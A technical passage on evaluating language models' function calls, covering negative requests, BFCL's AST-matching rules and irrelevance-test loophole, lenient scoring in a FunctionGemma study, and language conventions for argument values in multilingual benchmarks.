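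Xu and colleagues instead wrote negatives to mislead the model. They worked out from each plugin's description which requests should trigger it and which should not, and then generated three types of negative. The examples here apply their types to the shopping function:

- Type A requests vary in how far they are from the plugin's subject area. "Book me a table for two" is about food but not about shopping.
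- Type B requests resemble a supported request on the surface. "Add oat milk to my list of allergies" shares most of its words with a shopping request.
- Type C requests are in the right area but go beyond what the plugin can do. "Add oat milk to my cart every Monday" needs a schedule, which add_to_cart does not have.

They then measured how difficult each negative was by giving it several times to a fixed model, the reference router. If *K* is the number of runs, the score is the share of runs in which the router responded correctly:

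*p*(*x*) = (number of correct runs on request *x*) / *K*

A negative is easy if *p* = 1, medium if *p* is between 0 and 1, and hard if *p* = 0, which means the router got it wrong every time. Negatives that came out easier than planned were rewritten to be more deceptive and tested again. Hard negatives are good for distinguishing between strong models, but they produce much higher spurious-call rates than a phone's owner would see in a normal week. The method may also be slightly unfair to models related to the router, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

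### Five error profiles

The table gives the main results in percent. Missed calls and wrong arguments are shares of the positive requests, and spurious calls are shares of the negative ones. A judge model decided whether the arguments were right. The column headed "Wrong arguments when called" leaves out requests with a missed call and can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Missed calls | Wrong arguments | Wrong arguments when called | Spurious calls | Accuracy on all requests |
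|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 | 17.4 | 21.1 | 18.6 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.3 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 24.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 25.8 | 33.2 | 52.1 |

Newer models have come out since, so these figures no longer describe the best models available. The figures also depend heavily on how many hard requests the test contains.

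GPT-5.4 made argument errors on 25.8% of the requests where it made every required call, and only Qwen did worse. Its error rate across all positive requests was the lowest of the models, at 17.1%, but that rate includes the third of requests where it missed a required call and so could not make an argument error. Even the 25.8% may be too low if the requests it missed were the harder ones.

A model that calls functions too readily should miss few calls and make many spurious ones, and a model that calls them too rarely should do the opposite. GPT-5.4 had the highest rates of both errors, so it is poor at telling requests that should lead to a call from those that shouldn't. Making it call more or less often would reduce one error and probably increase the other. Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the first pattern, since it missed the fewest calls but made spurious ones on 29.1% of negatives.

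Claude's narrow lead over Gemini depends on the share of negatives in the test. Gemini was right on 81.5% of the negatives and Claude on 70.9%, but negatives are only a sixth of PluginEval. If they were more than a fifth, Gemini would come first, and if they were half, it would lead by about four points. Neither proportion is obviously correct. A developer whose assistant can spend money may care more about spurious calls than one whose assistant only looks things up.

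### The irrelevance test and its loophole

BFCL also includes negative requests. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, explains that BFCL's relevance detection test checks whether the model makes a call when one is appropriate, while its irrelevance detection test checks whether the model refrains when no call is appropriate.

The lawsuit_search call about Texas traffic laws comes from the irrelevance test. In every spurious call the three trained Llama models made there, the offered function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. Before this training, the same Llama model passed only 1.3% of the test's 240 requests. The model that called lawsuit_search made 17 spurious calls, the most of the three, but still had the best overall score, 85.2%.

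A model that does well on this test may still make unneeded calls on other data. The ToolACE and APIGen models passed 95.4% and 97.5% of BFCL's irrelevance requests, respectively. The diversity study also tested them on its own no-call requests, which come with functions chosen for their similarity to the request. A judge model accepted only 40.5% of the ToolACE model's responses to these requests and 69.4% of the APIGen model's.

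The irrelevance test also has a loophole, because a model passes by not making a call. A model that never calls anything gets full marks, as does one that tries to make a call but writes it in a format the software cannot read. The loophole is clear in Sassella and colleagues' results on version 3 of BFCL, given here in percent.

| Model | Single-turn, expert-written | Single-turn, from users | Multi-turn | No call needed | Overall |
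|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 81.1 | 30.8 | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 26.3 |
| Minerva-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 25.0 |
| FastwebMIIA-7B | 8.7 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 10.2 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 22.5 |

Minerva, an Italian model with no training in tool calling, completed none of the tasks that needed a function call, yet it beat Qwen3-8B by 22 points on tasks that needed no call. Sassella and colleagues explain why and advise treating such results as outliers. Their overall score is a plain average of the four categories, so a model that never calls a function can score at most 25%. Minerva's score still put it ahead of two models that got some calls right.

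Giving the no-call category less weight reduces the problem. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, the category counts for 10% of the overall score in version 4, so a model that never calls a function would score at most ten points if everything else requires a call. On PluginEval, where negatives are a sixth of the requests, the same model would have an accuracy of 16.7%.

Pooling the two complementary tests would not help. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 1,124 irrelevance requests and only 16 relevance requests, so a model that never called anything would be right on 98.6% of the pool. The evaluator has to score each group separately and then combine the scores. One way, long used for medical tests, is to add the two shares of correct responses and subtract 1:

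*J* = (share right on positives) + (share right on negatives) − 1

A model that never makes a call scores 0 (0 + 1 − 1), and so does one that handles every positive request perfectly but also makes a call on every negative one (1 + 0 − 1). On PluginEval's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.46, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.39 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.16.

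## Checking argument values by fixed rules

A model that chooses the right function can still pass it the wrong values. The easiest way to find such errors is with a program that applies the same rules to every call. Patil and colleagues wrote one for BFCL. It examines the structure of a call instead of running the function, which lets BFCL cover thousands of functions.

Small details of these rules determine whether many calls are marked correct. The description below is based on the scoring code for version 3 of BFCL that was added in March 2025 to Llama Stack (2025), Meta's open-source toolkit for building on language models. BFCL's current code may differ in places.

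### Acceptable answers

For each test request, BFCL stores the name of the right function and a list of acceptable values for each argument. For "add a carton of oat milk to my cart", the stored answer could look like this:

```
add_to_cart
    item:      ["oat milk"]
    quantity:  [1, ""]
```

The empty text `""` in the second list means the model may leave out the quantity, and the shop then fills in 1. For "add two cartons", the list would contain only 2, because a call without a quantity would put a single carton in the cart. Whoever writes the lists therefore decides for each request which arguments the model can safely leave out.

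### The matching algorithm

In Llama Stack's version, the model writes its call like a line of Python, such as `add_to_cart(item="oat milk", quantity=1)`. The program converts this line into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a representation of code that compilers also use. As *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains, the tree leaves out punctuation and whitespace, so calls that differ only in spacing come out the same. The program then works through these steps, stopping at the first error:

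```
score(output, stored_calls):
    calls = parse(output)
    if parsing fails or finds no call:        "unreadable output"
    if count(calls) != count(stored_calls):   "wrong number of calls"
    if the test expects a single call:
        return match(calls[0], stored_calls[0])
    for each stored call:
        take the first unused call that matches it
        if there is none:                     "no match"
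    accept

match(call, stored):
    if call.name != stored.name:              "wrong function"
    for each required argument in the schema:
        if the call lacks it:                 "missing required argument"
    for each argument in the call, in the order written:
        if schema or stored answer lacks it:  "unexpected argument"
        if its type differs from the schema:  "wrong type"
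        if normalise(value) is not in the
           normalised acceptable values:      "wrong value"
    for each argument in the stored answer:
        if the call lacks it and "" is not
           an acceptable value:               "missing optional argument"
    accept

normalise(text):
    change capitals to lower case and ' to "
    delete spaces and the characters , . / - _ * ^
```

Some reasonable calls fail because of how they are parsed. `add_to_cart("oat milk")` is valid Python and would work in many shops' software, but the parser keeps only named arguments, so the program reports that the required item is missing. The parser also cannot handle calls written in JSON. It does evaluate simple sums, so `quantity=1+1` counts as 2. The score therefore partly measures whether the model used the format the evaluator expected.

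The type check accepts a whole number where the schema specifies a decimal, but not the reverse, so 40.0 is an error if the schema declares a brightness level as an integer. To allow for variables, the check also accepts a value whose type differs from the schema's if the acceptable values have that type.

Normalisation applies only to text. According to a comment in the code, a model should not lose marks for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". For the same reason, "Oat-Milk" and "oatmilk" both match "oat milk".

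Deleting punctuation can also make different values identical. The dates "1/12/2026" and "11/2/2026" both become "1122026", and "-5" becomes "5". In Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's phone schema, the brightness level is text, so under these rules a call with "4.0" would pass when the user wanted 40. The program does not delete plus signs, so a phone number with a leading plus does not match the same number without one.

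The rules for lists and numbers are stricter. The items in a list must be in an acceptable order. If the shop had a function that added several products at once, the writer would have to store both `["oat milk", "bread"]` and `["bread", "oat milk"]`. Numbers must match exactly, so 0.33 and 0.333 also need separate entries.

When a request needs several calls, their order does not matter, but every call has to match. The pairing method can reject a correct answer. Suppose a user asks for "any plant milk, and also a carton of oat milk". The first stored call accepts oat or soy milk, and the second accepts only oat milk. If the model adds oat milk and then soy milk, the program pairs the oat milk with the first stored call, which leaves the soy milk for the second, and rejects the answer. It would have accepted the same calls in the opposite order. Requests with overlapping lists like these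 are probably rare.

### Five calls for one carton

The table shows the results of checking five outputs for the request "add a carton of oat milk to my cart". The reference for exact match has "oat milk" as the item and 1 as the quantity. AST matching uses the lists above.

| Output | Exact match | AST matching |
|---|---|---|
| `add_to_cart(item="oat milk", quantity=1)` | Accept | Accept |
| `add_to_cart(item="oat milk", quantity="1")` | Reject | Reject: wrong type |
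| `add_to_cart(item="oat milk")` | Reject | Accept |
| `add_to_cart(item="oat drink", quantity=1)` | Reject | Reject: wrong value |
| `add_to_cart(item="oat milk", quantity=1, unit="carton")` | Reject | Reject: unexpected argument |

The two methods give different results only for the third call, which leaves out the default. They would also differ on "Oat Milk" with capitals. If the writer had added "oat drink" to the acceptable items, AST matching would also have accepted the fourth call, but exact match allows only one answer.

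Whether the second call should fail depends on the shop's software, which might convert the text "1" to a number or stop with an error. BFCL's rule is defensible because the schema specifies an integer. But *UniACE* scores BFCL tasks with a judge model. The judge's prompt requires it to follow BFCL's standards strictly, then allows it to convert between text and integers. A judge following this prompt could accept the second call, so two published "BFCL scores" may not measure the same thing.

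Rejecting the fifth call seems right, since many functions fail when they receive an argument they do not define. However, the program also labels an argument "unexpected" if the function does define it but the writer of the stored answer forgot it. If the stored answer for "take me to Central Station" lists only the destination, the program rejects `start_navigation(destination="Central Station", mode="driving")` because of `mode`, even though the schema includes `mode` and driving is the default.

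### One label per failure

Each failed call gets the label of the first check it fails. A call that lacks a required argument and also has a wrong value counts only as missing an argument. The label can even depend on the order in which the model wrote the arguments. Consider two calls with the same two mistakes:

```
add_to_cart(item="oat drink", quantity="1")     wrong value
add_to_cart(quantity="1", item="oat drink")     wrong type
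```

A breakdown of errors by label therefore undercounts the mistakes that come later in the sequence of checks. If BFCL's own checker also stops at the first error, Yeats and colleagues, who used it, may have reported somewhat low shares of wrong values, because answers labelled with a different error could also contain wrong values.

Error labels are less informative for requests that need several calls. If one of two calls has a wrong value, the program reports only that it could not find a match. It records why each attempted pairing failed under that label, so an evaluator has to look there to find out what went wrong.

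The design of the functions also affects the error labels. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about databases into function calls in several ways. One version has seven general functions, including `filter_data`, which takes a condition such as "greater_than" as an argument. Another has 1,256 functions, with a separate one for each condition, such as `select_data_greater_than`. A model that mixes up "greater than" and "equal to" makes a wrong-value error in the first version and a wrong-function error in the second. This makes it risky to compare error profiles across benchmarks.

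Elder and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for arguments. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that are correct, recall is the share of the reference's arguments that the model got right, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The call with the invented unit has two correct arguments out of three, so its precision is 2/3. Its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8, whereas BFCL would give it 0. Partial credit helps show whether a model is improving during training. It is a poor measure of whether the model completed the task, because a bank transfer with the right amount, the right currency and the wrong recipient would also have two correct arguments out of three.

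### The FunctionGemma study

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's study of September 2026 shows how much the choice of rule can change a score. FunctionGemma is a Google model with 270 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Google's model already had a version specialized for seven phone functions, which create calendar events and contacts, show a map, send email, open the Wi-Fi settings and turn the flashlight on and off. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee wanted a model that could also make phone calls, send texts, open apps and control the screen.

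Their teacher model wrote roughly 9,500 examples, and they held back 965 of these as a test. About a third of the requests in the dataset need more than one call. The second test was Google's own, with 961 requests for the original seven functions. They then trained two new models from the base version of FunctionGemma, an extended model on only the new examples and a combined model on both datasets.

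Exact match in this study requires the same function names in the same order, and identical arguments after the program sorts them by name. The table gives scores in percent under this rule and under Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's more lenient "execution-aware" rule. It also gives the share of requests on which the function names were right.

| Model | New test: names | New test: exact | New test: lenient | Google test: names | Google test: exact | Google test: lenient |
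|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.8 | 29.3 | 37.6 | 86.0 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Google specialist | 35.0 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 99.8 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Extended | 100.0 | 76.5 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| Combined | 96.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

The Google specialist was the best model on Google's functions, at 90.3%, and the worst on the new ones, at 17.2%, below even the base model. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee think the specialist had become too likely to call the functions it was trained on. The flashlight results fit this explanation. On requests that began by turning the flashlight on, the specialist scored 95.3% on Google's test, where the function is `turn_on_flashlight`, but 6.8% on the new test, where the function is `turnOn_light`.

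The extended model chose the right functions for all 965 requests in the new test, so all of its 227 failures under exact match came from arguments. The study groups requests by the first call each one needs:

| First call in the request | Requests | Failed under exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Send a text | 114 | 80 |
| Open an app | 209 | 69 |
| Make a phone call | 42 | 42 |
| Send an email | 29 | 29 |
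| Check the battery | 65 | 7 |
| All others | 506 | 0 |

The phone calls failed because `dial_call` was missing, a yes/no setting that determines whether the phone dials the number directly or shows it on the dial pad first. The emails failed because another yes/no setting, `create_chooser`, was missing.

The model never produced `dial_call` correctly, which is odd because it was trained on examples from the same source, which presumably contained it. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee treat this as an omission by the model, but a fault in the program that extracts calls from the model's output could produce the same pattern. Checking the raw output would show which explanation is right.

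### When an omission is harmless

The lenient rule still requires the right functions in the right order and rejects invented arguments. Required arguments must be present and correct, except for two on a "safe-default" list, `dial_call` and `create_chooser`. The phone app fills in "false" for both. A call may also add or leave out any optional argument.

There is a good case for some leniency here, because a missing "false" in the model's output does no harm if the phone still calls the number the user asked for. Exact match also failed to show a difference between the two new models. Both got every detail right on 76.5% of requests, but the combined model got the functions or their order wrong on 39 requests, so the extended model scored higher under the lenient rule.

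The 100% is harder to accept because the lenient rule lets the model omit `dial_call` whether the reference value is "true" or "false". Rezagholizadeh and Samiee mention in their review of failures that the value is sometimes "true" in the reference calls. In their demo, "false" places the call directly. If the reference is "true" and the model leaves the setting out, the phone dials immediately when it should have shown the number first.

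Optional arguments are a bigger problem, and the empty text message is not the only case. Google's function for creating a contact requires a first and last name, while the phone number and email address are optional. On the 182 requests that began with this function, the base model scored 36.8% under exact match and 67.6% under the lenient rule, a gain of 56 requests. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee attribute such gains to missing optional fields. But if a user asks their phone to save a friend's number, a contact with only a name doesn't fulfill the request.

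The written rule also does not fully explain the scores. The plus signs missing from some phone numbers should count as errors, since the recipient of a text is a required argument. Yet for both new models, the lenient score on the new test equals the share of requests with the right function names, so the scoring program counted no argument errors in those requests. Perhaps the program accepted more than its description allows, or the dropped plus signs came from one of the other models.

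They expected a smaller gain from filling in defaults, with accuracy rising from 76.5% to roughly 84%. The score would be about that high if all 71 failed requests that began with a phone call or an email passed. The lenient rule also accepted the other 156 failures. Some of these requests probably contained a phone call or an email later on, since opening an app takes only the app's name and the rule does not accept a wrong name.

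Rezagholizadeh and Samiee wrote the safe-default list, and its two entries are the settings that account for the model's zero scores. They also wrote the phone app, so they should know what it fills in. But people who choose exceptions after seeing a model's errors can excuse almost any of them. Their schema lists `dial_call` as required, so a different app built on the same schema could reject a call that omits it. BFCL would also reject the call, because it checks for required arguments before it checks whether an omission is acceptable.

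A stricter form of leniency would fill in the defaults before comparing. Let *a* be the arguments in the model's call and *a*\* those in the reference call. Let fill(*a*) be *a* with the software's default added for each argument that *a* leaves out and that has a default. The evaluator accepts the call if

fill(*a*) = fill(*a*\*)

For "add a carton of oat milk", a call without a quantity passes, because both the call and the reference have a quantity of 1. For "add two cartons", the same call fails, because the default of 1 doesn't match the reference value of 2. A missing `dial_call` passes only when the reference is "false". A contact without the requested phone number fails, because a phone number has no default. This rule gives the same result as a well-placed `""` in BFCL's lists, without anyone having to mark the omissions by hand. It needs a trustworthy list of defaults, which the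 developer should take from the software before looking at any model's errors.

An evaluator can also report the exact and lenient scores together, as Rezagholizadeh and Samiee did. This adds little work. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the guide to the official BFCL software, describes generating and scoring a model's answers as separate steps, so an evaluator can store the answers once and score them under several rules.

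### Lists and similarity scores

Filling in defaults doesn't help when the model words a value differently from the reference. On Google's test, the specialist did worst at showing a map, where the argument is free text, such as a place name. It scored 74.3% there under exact match and 75.0% under the lenient rule. It scored 96.3% on requests that began by opening the Wi-Fi settings, which takes no arguments. On calendar events, which have a free-text title but a date and time in an exact format set by the schema, it scored 89.3%.

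Xu and colleagues consider exact text matching inadequate for arguments because the same meaning can be expressed in different ways. Semantic similarity is one alternative that still needs no judge. A language model converts the argument value and the reference into two lists of numbers, and a program calculates how close the lists are. The evaluator accepts the value if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

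*A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026), which compares logical arguments rather than function calls, gives example similarity scores of 0.804 for "dog" and "puppy" and 0.466 for "dog" and "monkey". With a threshold of 0.8, an evaluator would accept "puppy" in place of "dog" and reject "monkey". That may be fine for a photo search, but in a pet shop it could lead to the wrong order, since puppy food and dog food are different products.

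The two methods tend to make opposite errors. A list rejects correct values that its writer did not think of, such as "oat drink". A similarity score can accept wrong values that are closely related to the right one, as many wrong values in everyday requests are. "Almond milk" is close to "oat milk", and "Terminal 2" is close to "Terminal 3". A phone number with one wrong digit looks almost the same as the right one but belongs to someone else. Raising the threshold would exclude some of these values, but also some of the synonyms that the score was meant to accept.

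With a list, a developer can see why a value failed and correct the list. The release notes for Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind BFCL, include such corrections to the acceptable answers for requests with several calls. A corrected list also gives the same result for the same call every time, while a similarity score can change when the evaluator switches to a different language model.

Similarity scores add little when checking numbers, phone numbers, identifiers and arguments with a few permitted values, so fixed rules are the better choice for these. For free text, an evaluator could use similarity to find near misses, but not to decide whether a call passes. If a call fails only because it contains "oat drink", and the score shows that this is close to "oat milk", a person can check whether the shop treats them as the same product and, if so, add "oat drink" to the list of accepted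 values. The reviewer should do this for every model in the comparison. If only one model's near misses are reviewed, the list will gradually fit that model's wording, and another model will lose marks for writing "oat beverage" even if the shop treats that as the same product too.

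## Checking the language of argument values

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant in Spanish, "Llévame a pie a la farmacia más cercana" ("walk me to the nearest pharmacy"). With the small catalogue, a model could reasonably make either of these calls:

```
start_navigation(destination="farmacia", mode="walking")
start_navigation(destination="pharmacy", mode="walking")
```

The correct function call depends on the software that receives it. If the navigation app searches a map in Spanish, "farmacia" will find a pharmacy and "pharmacy" may not. If the app looks up the destination in a list of English place categories, only "pharmacy" will work. Some map services would accept both. The mode should be "walking" in every case, because it is one of the function's own settings and its default is the English word "driving", so a correct call can contain both Spanish and English.

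The schema doesn't specify a language for the destination, so an evaluator with no other guidance must adopt a rule about which languages to accept. The same question was unresolved for the Chinese address in the Octopus v3 comparison.

### Two opposite conventions

Chauhan and colleagues, who work at Amazon, require a value that comes from the user to stay in the user's language:

lang(*v*) = lang(*u*)

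Here *u* is the request and *v* is the value. The only exception is when the function's specification explicitly requires another language. Under this rule, "pharmacy" is an argument language mismatch.

*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) assumes that the software expects English values whatever language the user speaks, so it treats "farmacia", which the model copied from the request, as a mismatch. The paper describes English-only values as a common design choice but does not argue that it is the best one.

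The table shows how each convention would treat four possible destinations.

| Destination | User's language required | English required |
|---|---|---|
| "farmacia" | Correct | Wrong language, right meaning |
| "pharmacy" | Wrong language, right meaning | Correct |
| "drugstore" | Wrong language, right meaning | Right language, but fails strict matching |
| "panadería" (bakery) | Right language, wrong value | Wrong language, wrong value |

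Both studies translated the requests in BFCL. Chauhan and colleagues also translated the reference values that came from the user, while Luo and colleagues left the reference calls in English. If they had tested the same language, the same answer to a BFCL task could have passed in one study and failed in the other.

The models in Luo and colleagues' study often copied Chinese words into calls that should have been in English, and the model in Chauhan and colleagues' study often translated words that should have stayed in Spanish into English. Neither study's standard prompt told the model which language to use, so the scores partly measure how often a model guessed the evaluator's convention. A model trained to keep Spanish values in Spanish would probably score worse under an English-only rule, even though its calls would be just as sensible.

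### What the schema must state

A developer can settle the matter by stating the expected language for each text argument. Either of these definitions would do for the destination:

```json
"destination": {"type": "string",
  "description": "Place to search for, in the user's own language"}

"destination": {"type": "string",
  "enum": ["pharmacy", "bakery", "station"]}
```

The second gives a complete list of permitted values, so ordinary software can reject "farmacia" before the function runs. Such lists seem to help models too. Before any training, the model in Chauhan and colleagues' study used the right language for 92.3% of arguments with fixed values, 61.7% of names and 48.5% of free text.

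The rule has to be set for each argument, because arguments of the same function may need different rules. When a model calls a function that sends messages, it should leave the message in the user's language even if the priority argument accepts only "high" or "low". *BabelArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools in several languages, also defines its error category by argument, counting an error when a model gives a translated value to an argument that expects a fixed key or identifier.

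If the software accepts both languages, the evaluator should too. *FunctionChat-Bench* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a Korean benchmark built at the internet company Kakao, is an early example. In one test, a user asks for the time in Zurich. The reference call has the Korean for "Zurich, Switzerland", and a list of acceptable values contains the city's name in both Korean and Latin script. A model answered "Zurich, Switzerland" in English and passed. The models in that study are long out of date, but the method still works. With AST matching, the evaluator would store both spellings.

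Lee and colleagues limited this tolerance. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, they told models not to translate the user's Korean into English without a special reason. They had noticed that models tended to do this, and gave two examples of where it could do harm: a search term sent to a Korean database and the text of a message. They could also mark an argument as accepting only the reference value.

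A developer with access to the software can also run both calls and see what each returns. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Chauhan and colleagues could do this, because they scored calls by comparing them with references. When they describe a call as invalid or impossible to run, they are relying on their convention.

### Results when the software expects English

Luo and colleagues used BFCL's single-turn tasks that offer several functions. GPT-5 translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with little training data, and speakers of each language checked the results. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, which shares two authors with the study, gives these error rates in percent:

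| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |

All five models did worst in Chinese, which they surely know better than Igbo. This is because they often copied Chinese words into their calls but rarely copied Igbo ones. In Igbo, a larger share of the errors came from misunderstanding the request. So a model can have few language mismatches in a language it understands poorly.

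To test whether the models misunderstood requests or just wrote argument values in the wrong language, Luo and colleagues made another version of each request that kept the words needed for the reference call in English. A Spanish example would be "Llévame a pie a la pharmacy más cercana". Language mismatches fell sharply, and GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-70B sometimes did as well as they had in English. This is good evidence that the models had usually understood the requests.

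However, the mixed requests also contain the exact wording of the reference, which a full translation can lose. Luo and colleagues accepted translations of "queen-size bed" that meant only "a large bed", but still failed a model if it didn't write the original phrase. Replacing words with synonyms in English also substantially increased failures. Some of the gap between English and Chinese therefore comes from strict matching, and a shop's search might have handled the calls it rejected.

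Luo and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model to write all values in English, translating the request into English before giving it to the model, and translating the values afterwards. Each reduced mismatches in Chinese and Hindi, but none restored accuracy to the English level. Translation often produced an English phrase different from the one in the reference. Translating the request generally worked better than translating the values, because the translator had the whole sentence as context. In Igbo, the remedies did little and sometimes increased errors.

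### The Amazon study

Chauhan and colleagues report the share of turns (a turn is one user message and the model's response) that pass each of the five successive checks described earlier. In the last check, values can match the reference exactly or closely enough in meaning.

The training and test sets use 832 of the 5,048 turns in a translated BFCL dataset. A turn qualified if its reference call had at least one translated value or if a baseline model had used the wrong language on it. Including turns because the baseline failed on them lowers its starting score, and only about a sixth of the dataset qualified, so the results do not show how often an assistant would make this mistake in ordinary use.

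They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on Spanish examples only, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct calls. In reinforcement learning, it makes several attempts at each request, and training favours the higher-scoring attempts. The table gives results on Spanish requests, in percent, after similar amounts of training.

| Measure | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement | Both |
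|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call detected | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tool selected | 91.5 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
| Arguments complete | 91.5 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 93.6 |
| Language consistent | 52.3 | 63.8 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Full call matched | 32.3 | 40.4 | 51.5 | 54.0 |

Subtracting each row from the one above gives the share of turns that failed at that step. Before training, 39% of turns failed because a value was in the wrong language, 20% because of another fault in the values and 8% because the model called the wrong function. No turn failed because of a missing argument. The bottom row alone shows that two thirds of the calls were wrong, but not that language was the main reason.

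Chauhan and colleagues appear to have counted the wrong turns when estimating how much language contributes to the failures. They divide the gap between the last two measures by the total failure rate, which gives 30% before training and 47% after reinforcement learning, and conclude that language has become the main remaining problem. But the turns in that gap passed the language check and failed for another reason. The turns that did fail the language check make up 58% of failures before training and 36% after, so language's share fell.

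The comparison between training methods depends on when training stops. When Chauhan and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on separate validation data, imitation reached 79.1% on language and 67.4% on the full call, against 74.0% and 55.3% for reinforcement learning. However, imitation also lowered the model's accuracy on English maths problems from 70.8% to 62.2%.

Instructing the model to preserve the user's language, without training it, raised language consistency only from 52.3% to 59.9%. The model still tended to write argument values in English when the function's documentation was in English.

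The Spanish training also helped in other languages, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of Spanish words. On a test that shared few functions with the training data, average language consistency across Italian, Dutch and French rose from 45.6% to 57.9% with imitation and 57.7% with reinforcement learning. Imitation slightly lowered consistency in Dutch, from 55.2% to 53.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it in all three languages.

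The language check is looser than its definition suggests. A judge model gives each text value 2 points for the right language, 1.5 for a partial match and 1 for the wrong language, and the call passes if the average is at least 1.8. A call with four text values in the right language and one in the wrong language therefore passes, because it averages (4 × 2 + 1) / 5 = 1.8.

A value in the right language can still be useless. For "Reserva un vuelo a París para mañana" ("book a flight to Paris for tomorrow"), Chauhan and colleagues present `destination="París"` and `date="mañana"` as the corrected output, but many booking systems would need an airport code and a calendar date. Their bread example is more convincing, since a Spanish shop is likely to list "pan sin gluten" rather than "gluten-free bread".

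### Where the other language enters

In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the system prompt, the user's request and the function descriptions. Each could be in English or Arabic, which makes eight combinations. They ran five open-weight models on 14 categories of BFCL tasks and scored the calls with AST matching.

Changing the language of the request had the most consistent effect. In 392 comparisons where nothing else differed, English scored higher in 350, Arabic in 10, and the rest were ties. Accuracy fell by 5–10% on average with Arabic requests, though on some tasks it dropped from 80–90% to 40–60%. For the language of function descriptions, English scored higher in 322 comparisons and Arabic in 37. The language of the system prompt made much less difference, with a small but statistically significant advantage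 for English.

The models did worst when both the request and the descriptions were in Arabic, so a developer cannot assume that translating everything will help Arabic speakers. *SEATauBench* (2026) found a similar decline in conversations where some tools had descriptions in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Chinese. The average success rate fell from 0.68 with English descriptions to 0.55 with all five languages, and most of the drop came with the first added language.

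Kubrak and colleagues conclude that the models' logic for using tools is fundamentally centred on English. They may be right, but their test cannot distinguish a model that understands poorly from one that gives correct values in an unexpected language. They list the requests, function definitions and system prompts among the parts they translated, but do not mention the reference values. If those stayed in English, AST matching would have rejected correct values in Arabic. Scores fell less on tasks that only test whether a function is relevant than on those that need several calls, which fits this explanation, though the relevance tasks are also simpler. A language check like Chauhan and colleagues' would help to settle the question.

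### How to translate a test set

Some benchmarks start with data in languages other than English. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing dataset in 52 languages for scoring with BFCL's framework, and PluginEval's requests are in Chinese. But many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and a translator who treats a test item as ordinary text will make it invalid.

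Chauhan and colleagues' rules are a reasonable starting point. They translate values that express what the user said, and leave function names, argument names, permitted values, identifiers and fixed formats alone. They also keep names of people and places unless these have an established local form. For the pharmacy request, the rules give:

| Part of the test item | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
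| Request | "Walk me to the nearest pharmacy" | "Llévame a pie a la farmacia más cercana" |
| Function name | `start_navigation` | Unchanged |
| Argument names | `destination`, `mode` | Unchanged |
| Setting | "walking" | Unchanged |
| User's own words | "pharmacy" | "farmacia", unless the schema requires English |

Names are the hardest values to check. "París" is the normal Spanish spelling, but BFCL's normalisation keeps accents, so "Paris" would not match it. The stored answer should contain both spellings if the software accepts both.

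An automatic translator needs these rules in its instructions. In *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*, Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) told a language model to leave the function definitions unchanged and to translate arguments only where the target language was "reasonable". This protects the schema but lets the model decide whether to translate each value. They used the method to produce training data in Traditional Chinese, where an occasional bad example does limited harm. In a test, the same mistake would cause every correct answer to that question to be marked wrong.

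*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) gives examples of translating too little and too much. The benchmark tests agents on questions with short written answers, but the same errors can occur in function calls. In a German chess problem, the stored answer kept the English notation "Rd5", with R for rook, so an agent that correctly wrote "Td5", with T for *Turm*, would fail. In a question asking for a three-letter country code, the translator turned "CUB", for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub.

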